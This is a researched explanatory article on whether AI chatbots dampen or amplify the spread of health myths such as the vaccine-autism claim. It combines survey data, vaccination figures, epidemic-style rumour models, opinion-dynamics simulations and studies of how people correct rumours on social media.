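# Do widely used chatbots change how health myths spread through a population?

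## What it means for a health myth to spread, and where a chatbot comes in

A health myth is a specific, widely circulated health claim that good evidence contradicts. Many people now ask about such claims using AI chatbots, consumer products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions in conversation. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) states that about a third of US adults reported using AI for health information or advice as of March 2026. A chatbot's answer can weaken or strengthen a myth. No study has yet measured whether, across a population, more or fewer people believe and repeat health myths than would if chatbots did not exist.

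The claim that the measles vaccine causes autism is a good example of a health myth because researchers have studied it for so long. Children usually get that vaccine as part of the MMR shot, which also covers mumps and rubella. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), traced the claim in UNifeed's *WHO / TEDROS PRESSER* (2025) to a 1998 article in *The Lancet* that later proved fraudulent. WHO's expert committee on vaccine safety reviewed the question several times between 2002 and 2012 and each time found no support for a causal link, according to WHO's *Vaccines, Thimerosal and Autism Spectrum Disorder, evidence review 2010-2025* (2025). In November 2025 the committee examined 31 newer studies and reached the same conclusion, UN News reported in *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025).

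### Hearing, believing, repeating, acting

In a May 2026 poll of 2,480 US adults by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 66% had heard or read that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, a share that has held fairly steady for several years. Chatbots could raise that share, because a parent who asks a general question about vaccine side effects may first come across the autism claim in the answer, even if the answer rejects it. Some chatbot output also reaches people who didn't ask for it. On the social network X, the chatbot Grok replies to users underneath public posts, and DeVerna and colleagues point out that anybody scrolling past reads the reply too.

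Far fewer people are convinced. Fewer than one in ten adults told KFF that the claim was definitely true, while at least half chose "probably true" or "probably false", a group KFF calls the "malleable middle". The best figure for everyone who believes it with any degree of confidence is nearly a quarter of adults, which Shutt (2025) reported in *Poll* from KFF's April 2025 survey. KFF has seen no notable change in views of this myth since. Most of that quarter must therefore be people who would say "probably true". The question's wording probably lowers the figure slightly, because someone who only suspects a link can honestly answer that nobody has proven one. A chatbot seems most likely to sway unsure people, in either direction, because they have a reason to ask and no firm view to defend.

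People can repeat a claim without believing it, and many believers keep quiet. Some of the people who repeat this one have very large audiences. KFF's *Parents Who Lean Toward Believing False Claims about Measles* (2025) reported that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, had amplified some of the false measles claims then in circulation. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that in August 2026 President Donald Trump publicly blamed childhood shots for the rise in autism while ordering a reduction in them, although the order itself does not mention autism. A chatbot can do little about a claim that a public official makes to millions of people, beyond answering the questions that follow. It could matter more in ordinary conversation. One person may ask it to draft a post that pushes the myth, and another may paste its rebuttal into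 a family group chat. A third may ask the chatbot privately about a doubt they would otherwise have posted on a public forum, so other readers see neither the myth nor any corrections the post would have drawn.

The last stage is action, here a parent's decision to skip or delay a vaccine. Among parents who had skipped or delayed recommended childhood vaccines, 57% told KFF that the autism claim was definitely or probably true, against 30% of parents who kept their children up to date. The gap remained after KFF controlled for age, education and partisanship, but it does not establish which came first, because a parent who skipped a shot for some other reason may later adopt the myth as a justification. Across all parents, 36% leaned towards the claim. If the two groups cover nearly all parents, roughly two-thirds of those who lean towards the myth still keep their children on schedule. A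 chatbot could therefore change what parents think about autism without changing whether they vaccinate, or persuade a hesitant parent to book the appointment without settling the parent's doubts.

National figures for this stage have worsened. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects school vaccination records from the states. In the August 2026 update of CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024), MMR coverage was 92.4% for the 2025–26 school year, and about 280,000 kindergartners had no documentation of a complete MMR series. Coverage had been 95.2% in 2019–20, and Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions* (2026) attributes the rise in exemptions since then entirely to non-medical exemptions, which parents claim on religious or personal grounds. A community generally needs more than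 95% coverage to keep measles from spreading. By mid-November 2026 the CDC had confirmed more than 5,400 measles cases for the year, compared with 2,289 in all of 2025, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026). The United States then lost its official measles elimination status because the same strain had circulated there without interruption for 12 months or more, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026).

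Coverage fell for every vaccine in the CDC figures, including polio, and general distrust or missed appointments could lower all of them. We therefore shouldn't attribute the whole decline to one myth, let alone to chatbots.

The stages matter because a chatbot can increase the number of people who hear a myth while reducing the number who believe it. Suppose 60 people in 100 have heard a myth and a third of them believe it, which makes 20 believers. If chatbots bring the myth to ten more people but lower belief among those who have heard it to a quarter, then 70 people have heard it and only 17 or 18 believe it. A researcher who counted only mentions of the myth would report that chatbots had made things worse.

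### What to call it and how to count it

Misinformation is any false claim, and disinformation is a false claim spread by someone who knows it is false. A false claim about autism is misinformation when a worried grandparent forwards it. It is also disinformation if a seller of alternative remedies uses it in an advertisement, knowing it is false. A false answer from a chatbot is misinformation. Disinformation is also involved when someone has deliberately placed false text for the chatbot to pick up.

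Calling a health claim a myth requires good evidence that contradicts it, but doesn't require ruling out every conceivable effect, which no number of studies could do. On the claim that vaccines cause autism, the American Academy of Pediatrics counts more than 40 high-quality studies involving over 5.6 million people, as Pharmacy Times reported in *CDC’s Autism Statement Sparks New Concerns Over Vaccine Safety Messaging*.

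Myth prevalence is the share of a population that believes a myth, or leans towards believing it, at a given time. For the autism claim, it was 36% among US parents in May 2026. Chatbots dampen a myth if they lower its prevalence or how much people share it, compared with the same population without chatbots, and amplify it if they raise either.

Infodemiology studies such quantities. It examines how health information and misinformation are distributed in a population and what follows from it. Gunther Eysenbach, founder and editor of the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, introduced the concept in 2002 by analogy with epidemiology, the study of how diseases are distributed. Mackey, Baur and Eysenbach (2022), in *Advancing Infodemiology in a Digital Intensive Era*, recall that "misinformation" had no agreed definition at the time. Eysenbach therefore focused the field on the gap between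 the best evidence and what most people do or believe.

In practice, infodemiologists have mostly counted text and searches. *Infodemiology and Infoveillance* (Eysenbach, 2009) divides the measures into supply, which is what people publish online, and demand, which is what they look for. The supply measures include "information prevalence", the number or share of documents that mention a topic, and "information incidence", the number of new ones in a given period. To measure demand, Eysenbach had earlier bought a Google advertisement keyed to flu-related searches, because Google did not share its search data. The advertisement's statistics showed that these searches in Canada ran about a week ahead of visits to doctors. None of these measures shows how many people believe a claim. Both a page that debunks the autism claim and one that promotes it raise a simple keyword count by one, and Eysenbach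 acknowledged that no sound method existed for automatically tracking the prevalence of information that lowers vaccination rates.

COVID-19 brought the field to wide attention. In February 2020 Tedros warned that the world was fighting an "infodemic" as well as an epidemic, using a term from the 2003 SARS outbreak. WHO's *Infodemic* defines it as too much information, including false or misleading information, during a disease outbreak. This definition is broader than misinformation because it would also cover a flood of accurate but conflicting advice. In June 2020 WHO held its first infodemiology conference, with more than 100 experts from 35 countries. WHO (2021) published the resulting research agenda, which was based on 65 questions. The agenda put measurement first and called for new metrics to quantify infodemics.

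Chatbots have made measurement harder. Search engines can publish totals of what people look up, and other people can see social media posts, but only the user and the company that runs the chatbot can see their conversation. DeVerna and colleagues note that these companies offer researchers no standard channel for collecting such data. When people move their questions from Google to a chatbot, infodemiologists can no longer observe that part of the demand for information.

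### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from an enormous body of existing text, its training corpus. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The trained model contains statistical patterns and has no library of documents to consult. If the corpus contains many statements that vaccines do not cause autism and some that they do, both affect these patterns, and later training by the company influences which claim appears in the chatbot's answers.

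The training corpus stops at some date, so a model can present outdated guidance in the same confident tone as settled knowledge. It can also produce a fluent statement that no source made, which researchers call a hallucination. A false pattern may persist until the company adjusts the released model or trains a new one.

The other route is retrieval, in which the chatbot looks up web pages or documents when it answers and passes their text to the model along with the question. Retrieval can correct an outdated answer within minutes of a new page appearing, but it can introduce that page's errors just as quickly. DeVerna and colleagues caution that drawing on many sources does not guarantee that a system prioritises reliable medical evidence, and that models may fail to recognise an unreliable source.

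What a chatbot retrieves can contradict what its model learned in training, as a change to the CDC's page on vaccine safety shows. The page used to say that vaccines do not cause autism. On 19 November 2025, the agency rewrote it to say that this statement is not evidence-based, as The Transmitter reported in *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*. The new text, as quoted by Pharmacy Times, argued that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" of a link. A model whose training data ended before that day had learned from the old page, but a chatbot that retrieved the page a day later got the new one, from a government address that most ranking systems could reasonably rate as trustworthy. The model may still weigh the retrieved page against other sources and its training. But a check of the model's answers could easily miss the problem if it was done without retrieval,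 or in October, before the page changed.

### Compared with what?

Whether chatbots reduce or increase the spread of a myth depends on what people would have done without them. A parent with a question about autism would have used a search engine, scrolled through social media, or asked a friend or doctor. The right comparison is therefore with the same population in a world without chatbots. Comparing chatbot users with non-users is a poor substitute, because the two groups differ in age, education and many other respects.

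Suppose that 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether the measles vaccine causes autism, and that the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time.

| What the chatbot replaces | False answers without the chatbot | False answers with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts, wrong 30% of the time | 300 | 100 | 200 fewer |
| A doctor, wrong 2% of the time | 20 | 100 | 80 more |
| Nothing: the person would not have asked | 0 | 100 | 100 more, along with 900 correct answers |

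The chatbot is the same in every row. If everyone would otherwise have used either social media or a doctor, the chatbot reduces the number of false answers when more than about 29% of them would have used social media, and increases it when fewer would have. Knowing the chatbot's error rate, even precisely, isn't enough to tell which would happen in a real population.

Real populations are likely to include cases from all three rows. In the May 2026 KFF poll, 16% of adults said they had no health care provider they trusted to answer their questions, so a chatbot rarely replaces a good doctor for them. Others may be asking questions they would never have asked anyone. In an early 2026 survey that DeVerna and colleagues cite, 36% of those who used AI for health advice said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. The search engine baseline is also changing,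 because Google now places AI-written summaries above its ranked links. A person who gives up on a chatbot and searches instead may therefore read another language model's answer.

The table also rests on the doubtful assumption that every false answer is equally convincing. If people accepted 60% of what a chatbot told them but only 15% of what they read on social media, the chatbot's 100 false answers would produce 60 believers, while the 300 false posts would produce 45. The chatbot would then do more harm with fewer errors, although its 900 correct answers would also lead more existing believers to drop the myth. Each new believer may also tell others, and how much that adds depends on the myth's reproduction number, the average number of new sharers that one sharer produces when nobody has yet heard the claim.

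## What models of rumour spread predict when people consult a chatbot

Researchers apply the mathematics of epidemics, including the reproduction number, to rumours. We can use it to work out how a chatbot's effect on individual users would grow or shrink as those users tell other people or decide not to. We need other evidence to determine the size of the effect on individuals.

### A claim that spreads like an infection

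The simplest epidemic model is the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, which sorts a population of N people into three groups. Applied to a claim, the susceptible (S) have not yet taken it up, the infected (I) are sharing it, and the recovered (R) have stopped. Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2026), in *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread*, write it as:

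dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which one sharer creates new sharers when nobody has heard the claim, and γ is the rate at which sharers stop. If a sharer creates 0.3 new sharers a day (β = 0.3) and stays active for five days on average (γ = 0.2), the reproduction number R₀ = β/γ is 1.5. As the claim spreads, more of each sharer's contacts already know it, so the number of sharers grows more slowly and eventually falls. If R₀ is below 1, the number of sharers falls from the start. *Stochastic Delayed Dynamics of Rumor Propagation with Awareness and Fact-Checking* (2026) found the same threshold in a more elaborate model with sceptics, fact-checked people and delays.

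R₀ also determines the share of the population, z, that the claim eventually reaches, through the equation z = 1 − exp(−R₀z). This share is about 58% for an R₀ of 1.5, 80% for 2 and 94% for 3.

### Adding a chatbot

The following example is illustrative and its inputs are invented. Suppose that a share c of would-be sharers ask a chatbot before they share. With probability d, the answer talks them out of it. With probability e, the answer endorses the claim and they share it k times as much as they would have. Otherwise the answer makes no difference. The total amount of sharing is then multiplied by:

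1 − cd + ce(k − 1)

Let c = 0.3, d = 0.8, e = 0.1 and k = 1.5. Of every 100 people who would have shared the claim, 30 ask the chatbot. Of those 30, 24 drop the claim, 3 share it 1.5 times as much as they would have, and 3 share it as before. Total sharing falls to 77.5% of what it would have been. This lowers a reproduction number of 1.5 to about 1.16, and the proportion of the population that the claim ever reaches falls from about 58% to about 27%.

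Cutting sharing by less than a quarter therefore more than halves the claim's reach, because an R₀ of 1.5 is fairly close to the threshold of 1. If R₀ were 3, the same chatbot would reduce the reach only from 94% to 87%. With an R₀ of 1.5, the claim dies out once c exceeds about 0.44.

The chatbot amplifies the claim when e(k − 1) is greater than d, however many people use it. If k is 1.5, its answers must endorse the claim more than twice as often as they dissuade people from sharing it. A very agreeable chatbot might do that, and with e = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the claim's reach rises from 58% to about 62%. Rare endorsements could also amplify the claim if they lead to a great deal of sharing. With the original d and e, k would have to exceed 9, which seems implausible for a parent who asks one question but less so for someone who uses a chatbot to write posts in bulk.

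### Rumours that stop when they become old news

In the SIR model, people stop sharing after a random time, regardless of what those around them know. The statisticians Daley and Kendall proposed a different rule in 1965, which Maki and Thompson simplified in 1973. In both of these models, a spreader stops after meeting somebody who already knows the rumour, because it no longer seems worth telling (Rada, Coletti and colleagues, 2020, *The role of multiple repetitions on the size of a rumor*). When two spreaders meet, both stop in Daley and Kendall's version, but only the one who started the conversation stops in Maki and Thompson's. Either way, about 20% of a large population never hears the rumour. At the peak, about 31% are spreading it (Lebensztayn and Rodriguez, 2025, *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models*).

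Lebensztayn and Rodriguez also point out that these models have no threshold. Almost nobody knows the rumour at the start, so a spreader keeps finding new listeners and has no reason to stop. The lack of a threshold greatly affects what a chatbot can achieve.

In *Limit theorems for a general stochastic rumour model*, Lebensztayn, Machado and Rodríguez (2010) modelled a rumour that each person who hears it spreads only with probability q, and otherwise loses interest in at once. Their result for z, the share of people reached, can be rearranged as z = 1 − exp(−(1 + q)z), which is the SIR equation with 1 + q in place of R₀. The classic rumour models, where q = 1, therefore reach as many people as a claim spreading under the SIR model with an R₀ of 2. Because 1 + q is above 1 for any positive q, a chatbot that only lowers q can never make the rumour die out completely.

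This framework can also account for endorsement. In *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour*, Duan and Ganesh (2020) let spreaders stop only after a set number of failed attempts. If everyone needs two failures instead of one, the share of people who never hear the rumour drops from 20% to about 6%. If a chatbot's endorsement makes people continue through 1.5 times as many failures on average, the factor from the worked example can replace q.

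| Would-be sharers who ask the chatbot | Factor on sharing | Reach in the SIR model (R₀ = 1.5) | Reach in the Maki–Thompson model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 58% | 80% |
| 30% | 0.775 | 27% | 72% |
| 50% | 0.625 | Almost nobody | 66% |
| All | 0.25 | Almost nobody | 37% |

Part of the difference comes from the starting points. But even if a claim's reach in the SIR model started at 80%, it would fall to 61% when 30% asked the chatbot, compared with 72% in the rumour model. Reach falls less in the rumour model because the remaining spreaders take longer to meet somebody who already knows the claim, so each of them tells more people.

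People pass on some claims only after hearing them more than once. Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026), in *Social Physics*, call this complex contagion, in contrast to simple contagion, where one contact can be enough. Rada and colleagues modelled a version in which people start spreading a rumour only after hearing it a fixed number of times. Raising that number from one to two increases the share who ever hear the rumour from 80% to 88%, but reduces the share who ever spread it to 63%. Spreaders carry on for longer because the people they tell still find the rumour new enough to listen to. A chatbot that made people more cautious about a claim, without convincing them it was false, might also lead more people to hear it and fewer to spread it.

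All of these models follow a single wave of a new claim, so they poorly describe a myth as old and steady as the autism claim. A standard extension of the SIR model lets new people replace old ones, and the share reached then settles at 1 − 1/R₀. An R₀ of 3 would give 67%, close to the 66% of US adults who told KFF they had heard the autism claim. The chatbot in the worked example would lower the 67% to about 57%, but only over the decades a population takes to turn over. This rough calculation covers only how many people hear the claim.

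### Sceptics

A person whom a chatbot talks out of sharing might also argue against the claim. The SEIZ model has a group for people who hold back and influence others. Bettencourt and colleagues introduced it, originally to study how physicists took up Feynman diagrams. Its four groups are the susceptible, the exposed (E), the infected and the sceptics (Z). In the Twitter version that *CD-SEIZ* (2020) describes, exposed users have seen a post and will respond to it after a delay, infected users have already responded or retweeted, and sceptics have seen it and chosen to ignore it. Susceptible people leave their group through contact with either of the last two:

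dS/dt = −βSI/N − bSZ/N

The rate b measures how often sceptics contact people who haven't yet heard the claim. In the model from *Mathematical Modeling and Optimal Control of Untrue Information* (2023), each such contact turns the person into a sceptic with probability l and otherwise moves them into the exposed group, whose members may then share the claim. A parent who first learns of the autism myth from a chatbot answer that rejects it is in a similar position. If chatbots raise b while l is low, they introduce many people to the claim and convince few of them to ignore it.

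The SEIZ model has some support from data. *The Web of False Information* (2018), a survey of the field, reports that Jin and colleagues found it matched the spread of news and rumours on Twitter better than other models. However, the same group later found that rumours about Ebola spread in the same way as legitimate news. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the "sceptics" doubted anything, and many may just have been uninterested.

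*Rumor propagation meets skepticism* (Amaral, 2018) models sceptics who check sources and try to silence the people spreading a rumour. When their opposition is strong enough, two stable outcomes are possible, unlike in the SIR model, and the rumour's initial exposure determines which one occurs. If chatbots turned some users into such sceptics, those users could stop a rumour that starts in a small online group but fail to stop the same rumour when a health secretary repeats it on television.

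### Where the worked example is weakest

The example assumes that people who ask a chatbot share the claim as much as people who don't. Suppose instead that 10% of would-be sharers produce 60% of the sharing, and that none of them asks. If 30% of all would-be sharers still ask, they account for only about 13% of the sharing. The reproduction number then falls to 1.35 instead of 1.16, and the claim reaches 47% of the population instead of 27%. Even if all the lighter sharers asked, the reproduction number would stay slightly above 1. The effect depends on how much of the sharing passes through a chatbot, which surveys that count users do not measure.

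The effect of an answer may also wear off. Rai, Sharma and Meena (2025), in *IPSR Model*, studied prebunking, or warning people about a false claim or a misleading technique before they meet it. In one simulation, 37% of the population started out prebunked and were a tenth as likely as others to start spreading the claim. Under the paper's condition for an outbreak, this lowers the reproduction number from 2.5 to about 1.7, so the claim still spreads, though less widely. People in this simulation also forgot the warning twice as fast as others received it. At those rates, a campaign before the outbreak could keep only a third of the population protected, however long it ran. Consulting a chatbot once about vaccines could have a similarly short-lived effect.

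AI can also add new sources of the claim. In a survey titled *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience*, Google researchers Chung, Chaddha and colleagues (2026) argue that generative AI has made false content much cheaper to produce, whether someone intends to deceive or a model makes something up by accident. Kertész and colleagues similarly describe AI agents as both producing content and passing it on. In the worked example, suppose that AI-written posts directly expose about 18% of people to the claim, in addition to what they hear from each other. The claim's reach then returns to about 58%, which cancels the chatbot's entire benefit.

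A reproduction number (R₀) below 1 gives only partial protection against such posts, because each new source still starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − R₀) people, including the source. If R₀ is 0.9, the average chain has ten people. Doubling the number of sources roughly doubles the number of people reached.

### Fitting a model to real posts

Sikosana and colleagues tested whether adding psychology to these equations makes them fit real data better. They used the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people sometimes weigh an argument carefully and sometimes rely on quick cues such as emotion or popularity. In their model, the rate β changes daily with the emotional tone of posts, the likes and shares they receive, and their word count, a proxy for mental effort.

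The main dataset, FibVID, contains about 360,000 tweets related to COVID-19 misinformation from March to July 2020. Adding the three psychological measures reduced the typical error of the fitted curve from 906 to 856, or about 5.5%. This is a small gain, because adding adjustable measures nearly always improves the fit to the data used for fitting. The peak moved from day 150 to day 160 and rose from 6% to 7% of the modelled population. On MC-Fake, a collection of news rumours, the model produced a sharp peak of 38% around day 45. On Monant, which covers general health misinformation, the measures varied so little over time that they added almost nothing.

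Longer posts and higher engagement were both associated with slower spread in all three datasets. The engagement result is the opposite of what one would expect if popularity persuades people. Sikosana and colleagues suggest that moderation or corrections may explain it, and they warn against interpreting the coefficients as causal. They proposed robustness checks but did not run them. Their model has no social network, covers only a single wave, and does not include chatbots.

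In the SIR model, an R₀ of 1.5 leaves about 42% of people untouched. They are therefore wrong to criticise it for predicting near-universal exposure whenever R₀ is above 1, a pattern that real misinformation does not show. Their own version without psychological measures also models misinformation with three equations of exactly the SIR form. Its fitted rates, 0.204 for spreading and 0.139 for stopping, give an R₀ of about 1.47, and the claim reaches 56% of the modelled population. Their objection holds for claims with a high R₀, and 56% would be implausibly high for most false claims if it referred to a whole country. But an R₀ near 1.5 is at least a reasonable value for the worked example.

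### Opinions that move by degrees

People can also become more or less confident in a claim without fully accepting or rejecting it. The Hegselmann-Krause model represents each opinion as a number between 0 and 1. At every step, people move to the average of all opinions within a fixed distance of their own. If the distance is small, the population splits into camps that no longer influence each other.

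Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, added an AI "oracle" that answers questions by averaging what people in the community currently think. A person's next opinion is:

x(t + 1) = vO(t) + (1 − v)[wτ + (1 − w)m(t)]

Here O is the oracle's answer and v is the weight the person gives it. The true value is τ, and w is the weight the person gives to direct evidence of it, which is 0 for people without access to that evidence. The average of nearby opinions is m. Rodrigo simulated 500 people whose opinions started evenly spread between 0 and 1, with a true value of 0.8. People always took the oracle's answer into account in some runs, and in others only when it was close to their own view.

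When nobody had evidence and everybody listened to the oracle, it led them all to agree on a wrong answer of about 0.5, the average starting opinion. When people accepted only answers close to their own opinions, they usually stayed divided into groups with different opinions.

When everybody had evidence, all opinions eventually reached the truth, 0.8. The oracle could slow this down, although Rodrigo had expected it to speed it up. If people trusted the oracle heavily and gave little weight to evidence, their opinions first gathered around the oracle's average and then moved slowly towards 0.8.

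The oracle helped most when only some people had evidence. Without it, people who had evidence and trusted it strongly moved to the truth so quickly that their views became too distant for others to listen to them. An oracle that everybody listened to kept the two groups connected. Even when only 5% of people had evidence, the whole population could reach the truth if people gave the oracle enough weight.

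Rodrigo also tried an oracle that averaged only the opinions of people with evidence, much as a company might train a chatbot on medical journals. The oracle's answers then converged on the truth, but the population came little closer to it. In one run, only 5% of people had access to the oracle and they ignored answers far from their own view, so the population stayed divided even though the oracle was right. This would mean that a more accurate chatbot does little to correct committed believers in a health myth if they dismiss such answers too. Randomised trials of chatbot conversations provide evidence on whether they do.

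Rodrigo's general oracle can only repeat the community's average belief, which it updates at every step. A real chatbot can reject a claim that much of the public believes, because its training corpus includes medical research. Other models directly simulate the feedback between an AI and public belief by retraining the AI on people's beliefs. Rodrigo's oracle also never makes anything up. The results come from five simulation runs per setting, without a mathematical proof.

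### Language models standing in for people

Some researchers replace the equations with language models that play people. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play 21 personas, including a medical expert, a religious leader and a young parent. Each persona rewrote each of ten short news articles, then rewrote its own version, and so on for 30 rounds. After every round, another model checked how many of ten factual questions the text still answered correctly.

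The young parent persona lost the most, an average of 5.5 of the ten answers over the chain. Personas with strong political or religious identities also lost many, while medical experts and investigative journalists lost fewer than two. In chains that mixed personas at random, early distortions grew quickly.

This result does not show that young parents spread health myths. The score counts a missing fact the same as a false one, so a persona that shortens an article to its main point can fall into the researchers' "propaganda" category. Every persona also had to pass the article on, whereas real people ignore most of what they read and often forward the rest unchanged. And the articles were news stories, so the experiment shows how text changes when a model rewrites it repeatedly, not how an established myth gains new believers.

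There is also direct evidence that language models imitate people badly on this subject. For *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) used two surveys from the United States and one from South Korea, in which a total of 1,571 people had rated false claims. They gave various language models each respondent's profile, including details of the people the respondent discussed things with, and asked the models to answer as that person.

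The simulated answers broadly resembled the real ones. But in the health survey, the correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it was 0.61 among real people and 0.93 in the simulation. Demographics, attitudes and social networks together explained about 7% of the variation in real people's belief and 83% in simulated belief. Social networks helped predict both belief and sharing among real people but hardly mattered in the simulation, where attitudes such as trust in science were the strongest predictors. Changing the order or format of the profiles did not remove these distortions. Choi and colleagues suspect that the models rely on links that are common in their training text, where discussions of misinformation mention trust in science more often than personal networks.

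The 0.61 correlation also matters for the worked example, where d is the chance that an answer stops somebody from sharing, because a chatbot could change a person's belief without changing what they share. A simulation built from language models would turn nearly every change in belief into a change in sharing, so it would probably exaggerate a chatbot's effect, whether the chatbot reduces sharing or increases it. It would also treat a believer with forty like-minded friends much like one who never discusses vaccines, although the first is far more likely to keep the myth circulating.

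## How health rumours get corrected without chatbots

People were refuting false health claims in public long before they could ask a chatbot about them. Self-correction happens when people in a network question, refute or drop a rumour without official intervention. Chatbots might strengthen it by giving people better arguments, or weaken it by drawing questions away from places where other people would have answered them. How much we should worry about the second possibility depends on how well self-correction works.

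### The Chile earthquake and what came after

*Twitter under crisis* (Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo, 2010) examined how Twitter users responded to true and false reports after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake hit Chile in February 2010. It compared several stories that reliable sources later confirmed with several rumours that proved baseless. About half of the tweets about the false rumours denied them, while about 95% of the tweets about the true stories affirmed them, according to iRevolutions' *veracity of tweets during a major crisis* (2010). Fewer than 1% denied a true story, according to chato.cl's *Yahoo! Clues lets you explore how people search*. One of the true stories, about a tsunami, spread on Twitter while the authorities ignored it.

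Later events were less encouraging. Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, describe a study that found tweets supporting three false rumours about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing outnumbered denials by 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1. Security Magazine's *During Disasters, Active Twitter Users Likely to Spread Falsehoods* (2018) reported on two false rumours from Boston and two from Hurricane Sandy. It said 86% to 91% of active users spread the falsehoods, and nearly as many did nothing to correct them.

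Zubiaga and colleagues also collected 330 conversations from nine news events. Journalists on the team marked the tweet that settled each rumour, where they could find one. True rumours took a median of about 2 hours to settle, and false ones took more than 14. Before a rumour was settled, people mostly supported it, whether or not it was true. Denials outnumbered support only for false rumours that had already been debunked, even though the researchers counted requests for more information as denials. Users therefore seem better at repeating a debunking than at producing one. A chatbot that looks up a new rumour in its first few hours may also find no debunking to retrieve.

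### Ebola, Zika and COVID-19

How often people correct a health rumour varies greatly with the claim. Sell, Hosangadi and Trotochaud (2020), in *Misinformation and the US Ebola communication crisis*, analysed 3,113 tweets from the month after the first Ebola diagnosis in the United States in 2014. Of the tweets about the rumour that Ebola spreads through the air, 58% (26 tweets) refuted it, compared with 7% (4 tweets) of those about the rumour that politicians, the media or drug companies had created the outbreak. The counts are small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. People can look up how a virus spreads, but an official denial of a conspiracy won't reassure anyone who already suspects the officials. The autism myth combines a checkable claim with an alleged conspiracy, since some of its promoters accuse health agencies of hiding the evidence.

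For *Catching Zika Fever*, Ghenai and Mejova (2017) collected 13.7 million tweets about the Zika virus between January and August 2016. They searched the English ones for six rumours and paid online workers to label tweets as spreading a rumour, correcting it or neither. One rumour, much like the autism myth, held that vaccines, not Zika, caused microcephaly, a condition in which babies are born with unusually small heads. The labelled tweets included 2,853 that spread this claim and 846 that corrected it. Tweets spreading the claim did not rise and fall with tweets correcting it. WHO campaigned against the claim in February and March, but the claim peaked in April, after an advocacy website published an article about a supposed 1991 government document.

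The COVID-19 results look more like those from Chile. In *The Role of the Crowd in Countering Misinformation*, Micallef, He and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to sort 155,468 tweets about fake cures, such as garlic, and about the theory that 5G phone networks cause the disease. The classifier labelled 33,237 tweets as false claims and 33,413 as refutations. Ordinary users wrote 96% of the refutations, and the daily numbers of false and refuting tweets were closely correlated. However, the classifier made enough mistakes that the closeness of the two totals means little.

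| Source | Rumour | Tweets refuting it |
|---|---|---|
| Sell and colleagues | Ebola spreads through the air | 58% |
| Sell and colleagues | The Ebola outbreak is a conspiracy | 7% |
| Ghenai and Mejova | Genetically modified mosquitoes are linked to Zika | 14% |
| Ghenai and Mejova | Vaccines cause microcephaly | 23% |
| Ghenai and Mejova | An insecticide causes microcephaly | 30% |
| Micallef and colleagues | Fake COVID-19 cures | 49% |
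| Micallef and colleagues | 5G causes COVID-19 | 52% |

The Zika and COVID-19 percentages leave out tweets that neither supported nor refuted the rumour. The Zika counts include retweets but the COVID-19 counts do not, which probably explains some of the difference. If people retweet a false claim more than its refutation, counting only original tweets makes self-correction look stronger than it is. Zubiaga and colleagues found that denials received the fewest retweets of any kind of tweet, but Micallef and colleagues found that false and refuting tweets about 5G attracted similar engagement.

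### Who sees the correction, and when

Early corrections often fail to catch up with a rumour. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, a rumour spread that explosions at gas tanks would cause chemically contaminated rain. *Rumor Diffusion and Convergence during the 3.11 Earthquake* dates the first clear correction on Twitter to 90 minutes after the first rumour tweet, but the rumour kept growing much faster than the corrections. About 21 hours after it began, the city hall of Urayasu, near the tanks, denied it online and tweeted the denial to around 15,000 followers. Corrections then spread quickly and the rumour soon disappeared. This was an official intervention, so it isn't an example of Twitter users correcting a rumour on their own. The rumour may also have been fading by then, since people could see for themselves whether the rain had harmed anyone.

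Official denials don't always work well. *COVID-19–Related Rumor Content, Transmission, and Clarification Strategies in China* compares media reports before and after health authorities refuted four rumours. The share of reports that repeated the rumour fell in three cases and rose in the fourth, from 11% to 61%. For one of the three, the claim that a herbal remedy called Shuanghuanglian prevents COVID-19, the share fell from 80% to 12.5%, but the number of reports repeating the claim rose from 534 to 5,685 because total coverage grew so much.

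False news also tends to reach more people. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The Spread of True and False News Online*, traced about 126,000 Twitter cascades of stories that fact-checkers had rated true or false. A cascade is one original tweet and all its retweets. False stories reached more people, spread faster and passed through longer chains of retweets. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size*, compared true and false cascades of the same size in the same data, and the differences in shape almost disappeared. False news still produced larger cascades, but it did not seem to spread by a different mechanism. In the terms of the rumour models, its reproduction number is higher. A correction that makes people less likely to share should therefore work on false news much as it would on anything else.

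A claim may still influence people after they see it corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In one experiment, Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave people reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire.

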